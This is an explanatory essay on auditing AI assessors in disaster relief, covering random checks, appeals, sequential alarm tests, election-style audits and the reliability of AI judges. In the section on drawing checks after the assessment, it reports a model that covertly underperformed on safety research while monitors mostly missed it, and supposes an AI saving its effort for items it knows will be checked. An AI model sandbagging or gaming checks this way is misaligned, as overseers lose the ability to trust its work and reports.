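The drawbacks of a check include any delay it causes. The charity GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages in Mozambique because forecasts predicted severe river floods within days. Those villages did not flood, but some nearby villages that it had not enrolled did. Waiting for the floods to arrive would have prevented the mistake, but the money would then have come too late to help people prepare. The mistake wasted fairly little, since the money went to poor families, 90% of whom had been through a significant flood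 in the previous year.

### Whose losses count

In the grant example, checks of flagged buildings save money the agency would otherwise waste, while checks of unflagged buildings help households the AI missed. At the assumed values, a check of a flagged building improves decisions by nearly eight times as much as a check of an unflagged one. This result depends on the $8,000, which is the agency's judgment of how bad it is to leave a family without shelter. If the agency put that harm above about $48,000, checks of unflagged buildings would be worth more. Above about $94,000, it should also give the grant to every unflagged household it cannot check.

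Togo's government had to make such a choice in 2020, when it had enough money to help 29% of people in its 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts) during the COVID-19 pandemic. It used a machine-learning model that estimated poverty from mobile phone records. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the model wrongly excluded 53% of the poorest 29%, while the other methods the government could have used would have wrongly excluded 59% to 78%.

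The 53% error rate covers only phone subscribers. The government paid through mobile phones, so people without a phone could not receive the money, and the survey that measured the errors did not include them.

A charity can also overlook excluded people when it evaluates its own programme. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, GiveDirectly used a Google AI tool to find places with both storm damage and poverty, CBS News reported. *Cash as Recovery* (Hamilton, Stith and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round in North Carolina, which paid $1,000 to each of 1,462 recipients. Recipients had to live in areas that GiveDirectly classed as "high damage" and use Propel, an app for managing food benefits. In the follow-up survey, 303 of them described how they had used the money and how they were recovering. Nobody surveyed households outside the selected areas, so the evaluation cannot show how many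 badly damaged homes the map or the app requirement excluded.

In June 2025, nine months after the storm, GiveDirectly opened a second round to Propel users throughout five rural counties, partly to make access fairer.

An agency can decide in advance how many eligible people it is willing to miss. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, built a method that lets an agency do this with poverty maps made from satellite images. Their model explained 75% of the variation in wealth between African neighbourhoods, as good as the best earlier models. But the median 90% interval for one neighbourhood was 28.7 points wide on a 100-point scale. An interval that wide around the average would run from households with few durable possessions to those with televisions and refrigerators. When they used the model's best guesses to decide which neighbourhoods were below a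 poverty line, 84% of the decisions were right, but 20% of the poor neighbourhoods were wrongly excluded.

To fix this, they add a safety margin. They measure how far the model overestimates the wealth of each neighbourhood that was surveyed, found to be poor, and left out of its training data. They then set the margin so that a new poor neighbourhood has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly excluded. A second margin limits the chance of wrongly including a neighbourhood that is not poor. With both limits at 5%, the method classified 69% of neighbourhoods and left the rest undecided.

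Under this approach, an aid agency pays where the estimate is clearly below the eligibility line, withholds aid where it is clearly above, and surveys the neighbourhoods in between. In simulations for 17 countries, this gave more aid per eligible recipient, on average, than surveying every neighbourhood or paying them all.

To limit wrongful exclusions to 5%, the method needs at least 19 known positive cases, because a new case from the same population has a 1 in 20 chance of being more extreme than all 19. The invented city's 500 random checks would find about 25 destroyed buildings, which is just enough. But the AI would have to give each building a score, because its yes-or-no flags alone miss 40% of destroyed buildings. The limit also applies only on average, so all the wrongful exclusions could fall on one group. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a new calibration survey in each region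 where an agency uses the method.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* found that a household survey identified the poor in Bangladesh most accurately, but that phone data became more cost-effective in national programmes, where the government would have to screen very large numbers of households.

### Appeals as checks

An appeals process lets people tell an agency about errors it would otherwise have to find itself. After Nepal's 2015 earthquakes, the National Reconstruction Authority used field surveys, not an AI, to decide who could receive a housing grant of 300,000 rupees. It received 207,861 complaints. By July 2017, it had found 35,229 of the households that complained eligible, and about 122,000 others were still waiting for a survey, according to The Kathmandu Post's *NRA says 31,979 pending grievances addressed* (2017).

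Results differed greatly between groups of complaints. A later re-survey of 25,314 households upheld 73% of complaints (The Kathmandu Post's *6,736 families ‘ineligible’ for house rebuilding grant*, 2018). In another group of 42,742, the authority added 4,644 households, or 11%, to the list of beneficiaries (Onlinekhabar's *4,644 additional households to receive reconstruction grant*). Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the error rate among people who did not complain.

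Some people also find it harder to prove their case. Amnesty International's *Building Inequality* (2017) quotes a Nepali survivor who had no proof of ownership because the landowners had not provided verification.

The US Government Accountability Office analysed decisions made from 2016 to 2018 by FEMA, the federal disaster agency. *Disaster Assistance* reports that about 153,000 applicants appealed, fewer than 4% of the total, and that 30% of those who appealed succeeded.

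| Applicants | Share who appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 5.0% | 33% |
| Renters | 1.5% | 19% |
| Income below $10,000 | 5.7% | 32% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | 2.5% | 29% |

About 46,000 people won their appeals. FEMA made about 46,000 mistakes if everyone else's decision was right, and about 1.3 million if the other applicants had equally good cases. We cannot tell from the appeals which figure is closer. Some successful appeals may not reveal a mistake, since FEMA also refused people who had not sent enough evidence, and they could send it later.

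Renters appealed less than a third as often as homeowners. They may have had fewer good cases, as their lower success rate suggests, or more trouble proving their losses. The poorest applicants appealed more often than the richest. Even so, GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2026) says that survivors still faced long waits on FEMA's helpline.

Appeals are also one-sided, because people rarely complain about money they received by mistake. If an agency used appeals alone to correct an AI, it would not learn about the people the AI wrongly paid. It would learn about people the AI wrongly left out, but mostly those who know how to complain.

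It can avoid this by treating appeals as a separate stratum. Suppose 300 households in unflagged buildings appeal in the invented city, and 200 of them have lost their homes. The agency could visit all 300, then use Neyman allocation to divide the remaining 200 checks between 37 flagged buildings and 163 unflagged ones whose residents did not appeal. It would find about 222 destroyed buildings, and its estimate of the total would be unbiased, with a standard error of about 1,120. Without the appeals, sending 400 checks to flagged buildings and 100 to unflagged ones would find fewer destroyed buildings and give a less precise estimate.

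### Checks before irreversible acts

The agency has to make the check before it does anything irreversible, such as demolishing a house, because an appeal can't restore the house afterwards. An appeal can correct a wrongly refused grant, although the delay may do harm.

The invented city's AI is right about 95% of all buildings but wrong about 49% of the flagged buildings, the only ones anyone would consider demolishing. The relevant accuracy is the chance of being right about the particular building, given everything known about it.

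Even a very low error rate may not be low enough to justify skipping inspections. If wrongly demolishing a home causes $100,000 of harm and an inspection costs $50, the inspection is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below 1 in 2,000. By the "three divided by n" rule, the agency would need about 6,000 random checks of flagged buildings without an error to show that the AI's flags are that reliable. The city has only 5,850 flagged buildings, so it would be simpler to inspect each one before demolishing it.

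A rescue crew, by contrast, may be right to dig at a flagged building without waiting for an inspector, because someone trapped there could die in the meantime. If the crew finds nobody, it has lost time that it could have spent elsewhere.

A military strike is irreversible and can kill people if the target is wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles struck a school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), which also cites press reports based on US officials,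 adds that the military ignored warnings.

AI's role in the strike remains disputed. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

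The Pentagon's findings could clarify this, but it has kept them secret. Investigators began work in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, lawmakers called for the findings to be released, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Newsweek reported that it was still unreleased on 26 November.

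If the press accounts are right, the evidence about this site was out of date, and a good average record at other sites could not make up for that. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek. Even if 99% of 1,000 targets were correctly identified, ten would be wrong. Human approval might not catch these errors, because a person who relies on the same old images as the software is likely to make the same mistake. A useful check needs recent evidence from an independent source, and a person with enough time to examine it and the authority to stop the strike.

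The US military's regional command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could help if the AI checks target records against recent images and detects, for example, that a building is now a school. If it only compares old records with one another, it may confirm the error.

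## Auditing an AI assessor over time

The evidence about the school in Minab was reportedly out of date, and an AI's track record can go out of date too. An agency that uses the same AI for weeks or months has to keep deciding whether it can still rely on the results.

The AI's accuracy can change even if the model stays the same. An aftershock can bring down buildings that the map shows as standing. If the relief effort moves from the invented city to one where the earthquake destroyed only 1% of buildings, the share of flags that are wrong rises from 49% to 83%, although the AI recognizes damage just as well as before. A new satellite may photograph the ground at a different angle or a coarser resolution. The company that supplies the model may also update it, perhaps without telling the agency.

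Some changes are harmless, and an agency that reacted to all of them would waste a lot of time. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that an alarm should sound only when the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Its rule raises the alarm when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original one by more than that tolerance. Software can detect that new images look different from old ones, but the agency needs ground checks to find out whether the AI makes more mistakes on them. It therefore needs to keep making a few random checks, such as five flagged buildings a day.

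### A test that allows daily looks

Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for repeated looks at the data, but people who receive new results every day will look at them every day. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned look, and each further look adds another chance of missing it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 results and recalculated the interval after each new result. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the series. Intervals from a sequential method, which is designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5% but were wider.

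A simple sequential test works like a series of bets. Suppose the agency sends repair crews straight to flagged buildings and wants to stop doing so if more than half of the flags are wrong. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each time it checks a randomly chosen flagged building, it multiplies the score by 1.3 if the flag is wrong and by 0.7 if it is right. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

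If exactly half of the flags are wrong, the average multiplier is (1.3 + 0.7)/2 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Otherwise, stopping at $20 would leave the gambler with more than $1 on average, and the game would not be fair. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the general result, called Ville's inequality. If fewer than half of the flags are wrong, the score tends to shrink. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the checks continue and however often anyone looks at the score.

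The table shows a possible run in the city where 83% of flags are wrong.

| Day | Wrong flags among those checked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 7.99 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 15.98 |
| 5 | 1 of 1 | 20.77 |

The alarm comes at the 21st check, after 17 wrong flags. Smaller changes take longer to detect. Detection takes about 20 checks on average when 83% of flags are wrong and nearly 70 when 65% are.

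Earlier results also stay in the score and can slow the test down. If inspectors have already checked 100 buildings in the first city and found half of the flags wrong, the score will have fallen to about 0.009, and the same test would take about 50 checks in the second city instead of 20. The agency can avoid this by restarting the score whenever it knows that something has changed, such as the region, the satellite or the model.

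Podkopaev and Ramdas describe detecting unannounced changes by starting a new test at every check and raising the alarm when any test reaches the limit. This method will eventually give a false alarm, so the agency can only control how often false alarms happen. With a limit of 1,000 instead of 20, false alarms come at least 1,000 checks apart on average, and the change to 83% takes about 45 checks to detect.

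The unflagged buildings need a separate test, which is much slower. Suppose the agency can accept that 3% of them are destroyed. A fair bet at that rate doubles the score for each destroyed building and multiplies it by 0.969 for each intact one. If the true share has risen to 6%, the alarm takes more than 250 checks on average to go off, or over seven weeks at five a day. An agency that checks only flagged buildings could fail to notice for months that the AI is missing more destroyed ones.

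AI-generated labels can slightly shorten the delay before an alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitored a small language model that answered questions, and gave it harder ones from step 200. At each step, they combined one human label with 15 AI labels, using the correction from prediction-powered inference. The model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone, about step 500 with the AI labels added, and about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the AI labels.

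Even the fastest of these alarms needed about 170 human labels to go off after the error had passed the limit. Part of the delay comes from averaging all errors since the start, which lets good early results offset bad recent ones.

### Election audits

The test above lets the agency keep relying on the AI until the checks show that it shouldn't. Risk-limiting audits of elections reverse the burden of proof. Officials treat the machine count as unconfirmed until randomly drawn paper ballots support it, and if the sample never does, they count every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the announced winner did not really win. Only a full count can replace the announced result, so an audit can't overturn a correct one.

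In the simplest kind, a ballot-polling audit, auditors only need to know who won and by how much. Suppose the machines gave the winner 60% of the valid votes. The auditors allow one percentage point for error and keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply the score by 1.18 (2 × 0.59) each time they draw a ballot for the winner, and by 0.82 (2 × 0.41) each time they draw one for anyone else. If the score rises above 9.9, they confirm the result at a 10% risk limit. If it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot. The shortest possible audit is 14 ballots, all for the winner, which bring the score to 10.15.

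The audit checks an average of 120 ballots if the winner really has 60% of the votes, 480 with 55% and 3,860 with 52%. The number of votes cast hardly affects these averages. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where 13.7 million people voted.

A comparison audit usually needs fewer ballots because auditors compare each ballot with the machine's record of it. Suppose the reported margin is 10% of ballots cast, but the announced winner actually lost. Errors must then have inflated the margin by at least ten votes per 100 ballots. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to the margin, by giving a loser's vote to the winner, so at least 5% of the records must be wrong. The chance that 59 random ballots would all match their records is then at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, which agrees with the earlier "three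 divided by n" rule because 3/59 is about 5%.

The rule that Lindeman and Stark give is slightly stricter because it also allows the audit to continue after an error. With no discrepancies and a 10% risk limit, the number of ballots is

n = 4.8/m,

which is 48 for a 10% margin. The required number grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the risk limit, so a 5% limit needs about 30% more, or about 62 ballots. Errors that favoured the winner make the audit longer. At a 10% margin and a 10% risk limit, each one-vote error adds 14 ballots, and each vote moved from a loser to the winner adds 70.

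Auditors in Merced County, California, used this method to confirm the results of two city contests in 2011. They drew 198 of 7,120 ballots, and every one matched its record. According to Pennsylvania's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*, officials audited 55 batches of ballots from 32 counties and found seven discrepancies, none larger than two votes.

Such audits depend on conditions that are hard to meet after a disaster. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) requires paper ballots marked by voters, a secure chain of custody and a list of all the ballots that does not come from the voting system. A relief agency's list of buildings may be years old, or it may come from the same images as the damage map. Ballots also stay unchanged in their boxes, and auditors can retrieve any of them. After a disaster, aftershocks and repairs change the buildings, and inspectors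 can't reach every street. Election officials agree on what counts as a vote before the audit starts, but the two ground surveys in Türkiye disagreed in almost a quarter of cases on whether a building had collapsed.

Voting machines also make far fewer mistakes than the invented city's AI. In Merced, the auditors planned for one error in each direction per 1,000 ballots, while the AI is wrong about 49 buildings in 1,000. Finally, a full count is a realistic fallback for an election, but the agency's ten inspectors would need 1,000 days to check every building.

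### Checking a written situation report

Language models can also write situation reports from damage maps, messages and inspectors' notes. A paragraph in such a report may be only partly right, so its claims need to be checked separately. The sentence "The eastern bridge is open and 300 households in the harbour district have no water" contains at least two claims that a person can check. Every claim needs a place and a time, since a bridge open in the morning may be closed by the afternoon.

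A claim can fail because the model misreported its source or because the source itself is wrong. A reader can find the first kind of error by comparing the claim with its source, while finding the second takes a call or a visit. Comparing texts takes less work, so it can cover many more claims, but it will not catch a false message that the model repeats accurately.

Some claims matter much more than others. Suppose ten of a report's 120 claims could send people into danger or leave them without care if they were wrong, such as which roads are open and which hospitals are working. The agency should check all ten before anyone acts on them, then check 20 of the other 110 at random. If three of the ten and one of the 20 are wrong, the estimated number of false claims is 3 + 110/20 = 8.5, or 7% of the report's claims. Pooling the 30 checks would give 13%, because the important claims make up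 a third of the sample but only a twelfth of the report.

To find what the model left out, the agency has to start from the sources. Checking the report's claims can't reveal omissions, just as visiting flagged buildings can't reveal missed ones. Suppose 400 messages arrived that day. A person who hasn't seen the report reads 40 of them, drawn at random, and decides that eight contain something the report should mention. If two of the eight are missing from the report, the model left out an estimated 25% of what mattered. With only eight cases, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 65%, so the agency would have to combine results from many days. It should also phone a few randomly chosen districts, because some emergencies may not appear in any message.

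A single bad message can make several claims in a report false, so claims from one report form a cluster, like buildings on one street. To test the effect of ignoring such clusters, Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good AI systems working on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly declared one system better than another in 18.8% of simulations. When they accounted for tasks sharing a project, this fell to 3.5%.

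*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) adapts the tuned correction to scores built from several small judgments. In a test on product searches, adding AI judgments to 30 human-labelled queries reduced the standard error by 21%, about the same reduction as increasing the number of human-labelled queries to 48. Divekar suggests using the same method to assess the accuracy of claims in a text but has not tested it there.

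### Auditing AI judges with few human labels

An AI judge could check far more claims than people can, but the agency has to know how often the judge is wrong before relying on it. Several papers from 2026 try to measure this with as few human labels as possible.

A single error rate can be misleading. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that read records of other AI systems' actions and decided whether the systems had completed their tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. If an evaluator corrects every system's score with one average rate, systems that produce long records will look worse than they are. In a simulation with four systems, this correction never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts, and one system's score was off by almost 25 percentage points. When people reviewed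 a random sample of each system's records instead, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use active sampling that gives every item at least a minimum chance of human review. They update the confidence interval after each item and can stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The method remains valid even if the AI judges are biased or make the same mistakes as each other, because a random draw decides which items people review.

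Gao and colleagues' method lets an auditor look at the results at any time. On Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. But an ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 random labels and no AI, if the auditor plans to look only once. Because looking at any time takes many more labels, an agency that can fix its sample size in advance should do so.

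With only five to 50 human labels, a random sample gives a noisy estimate of how well an AI judge agrees with people. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) tries to choose a more typical sample. It draws 20 random sets of items and compares the judge's scores with those of other AI models. People then label the set in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with those models across all the items. On average, this reduced the estimate's error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels than random choice, but it beat random choice in only 53.8% of individual trials. It also doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, and it depends on other AI models to identify a typical set. An agency that has to defend its figures would do better with a plain random sample.

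### Can a second AI replace the human check?

Two AI systems often make the same mistakes, which limits how many of each other's errors they can catch. *SciIntBench* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether AI responses followed the norms of research integrity. The two judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. Three people also labelled about 1,000 of the responses, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5.5's on 90.8% and Claude's on 91.5%.

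These figures imply that the two judges share many errors. GPT-5.5 differed from the human majority on 9.2% of responses but from Claude on only 3.7%. If the judges agreed as often on the human-labelled responses as on the rest, they gave the same wrong verdict on at least 5.5% of them. Both would have been wrong on less than 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. A team that sent human reviewers only the cases where the judges disagreed would therefore miss most of GPT-5.5's mistakes.

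Adding AI judges doesn't necessarily make assessments more accurate. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calculates how to divide a budget between judges with different prices and levels of noise. It assumes that every judge is right on average. If the judges share a bias, extra judging reduces random noise but leaves the bias in place. Running one judge several times and taking the majority verdict can even lower accuracy. If the judge is right 40% of the time on a certain kind of item, the majority of three independent runs is right only 35% of the time.

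*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes the independence of judges' errors among four components of their reliability. It measures independence by the correlation between the judges' errors and by a panel's improvement over a single judge, both of which require human labels. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the error of a three-judge estimate made without human labels grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' mistakes became more alike. When people reviewed a random 10% of items, the error stayed below one point.

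AI judges do worse still where experts struggle to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five points, so even the best model's advantage over guessing is uncertain. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These newer models were no better at this task, although they had improved at many others.

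A second AI can still help decide which items people check, as long as people also check a random sample of the items on which the two systems agree. Only that sample can reveal the mistakes the systems share.

### Drawing the checks after the assessment

An agency should finalize the AI's estimates before drawing the sample of buildings to check. Suppose the company that supplies the map learns which 500 buildings the inspectors will visit. If its analysts recheck the images of those buildings and correct the map there, the inspectors will find almost no errors. The agency will then report about 5,850 destroyed buildings with a tiny standard error, although the rest of the map is as wrong as before. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people naturally take more care over work they know someone will check.

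An AI system's effort can also vary in ways that are hard to see. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. If nothing distinguishes the items people will check from the rest while the AI is working, it can't save its effort for them.

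Election auditors have a procedure for this. In Merced, they posted the machine's reading of every ballot online before the audit, so that anyone could confirm the readings did not change. Each of the four people present then supplied two digits of a starting number, called a seed, and a public program turned the seed into a list of ballots to check. Anyone could reproduce the list afterwards, though nobody could have predicted it. Lindeman and Stark recommend rolling dice for the seed and reject letting officials choose the ballots, since officials may have reasons to avoid certain ones.

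A relief agency can do the same by saving a dated copy of the map, giving it to an outside organization, and then randomly selecting places to check on the ground. If the system produces estimates every day, the agency needs a new random selection each day after the estimates are final. It should also withhold the results of the checks from the supplier until the test is over.

### When to suspend reliance

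Before it starts monitoring, the agency should write down what will happen after an alarm, because people who have come to depend on a map will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The rule has to name the use of the map it covers, the error limit, the acceptable chance of a false alarm and the person who can stop that use.

Some events justify pausing the use of an AI assessor before there is evidence that its accuracy has fallen. Ameur and colleagues' guarantee for their sequential method applies only to a system that does not change, so it no longer holds once the developer updates the model. An agency can treat an updated model, a new type of image or a strong aftershock as the start of a new assessment, and require new evidence of accuracy before relying on the results again.

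To collect that evidence, the agency can reverse the bets, as in an election audit. It starts a new score at 1, multiplies it by 1.4 for each correct flag and by 0.6 for each wrong one, and resumes using the flags when the score reaches 20. If at least half of the flags are wrong, the chance that it ever resumes is at most 5%. If 30% are wrong, the agency needs about 40 checks on average. If only 7% are wrong, as in the city where the earthquake destroyed 40% of the buildings, it needs about a dozen.

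In the original city, where 49% of flags are wrong, this score and the one that raises the alarm will probably both stay below 20. The AI's error rate is too close to the limit for a small number of checks to show which side it is on. The agency has to decide in advance what to do in such a case. It could keep using the map if a wrong flag only wastes an hour of a crew's time, but it should not if a wrong flag could lead to someone losing their home.

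Monitoring several regions makes false alarms more likely. With ten separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40%. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests keeps the total chance at or below 5% and raises the limit for each score from 20 to 200. Detecting the change to 83% wrong flags in a region then takes about 35 checks instead of 20.

An alarm about one use of the AI's map does not mean the agency has to stop the others. If too many flags are wrong, the agency can have inspectors visit flagged buildings before sending crews. It can still use the map to divide the city into strata and to estimate the total, because random checks keep those estimates unbiased even when the AI is inaccurate.
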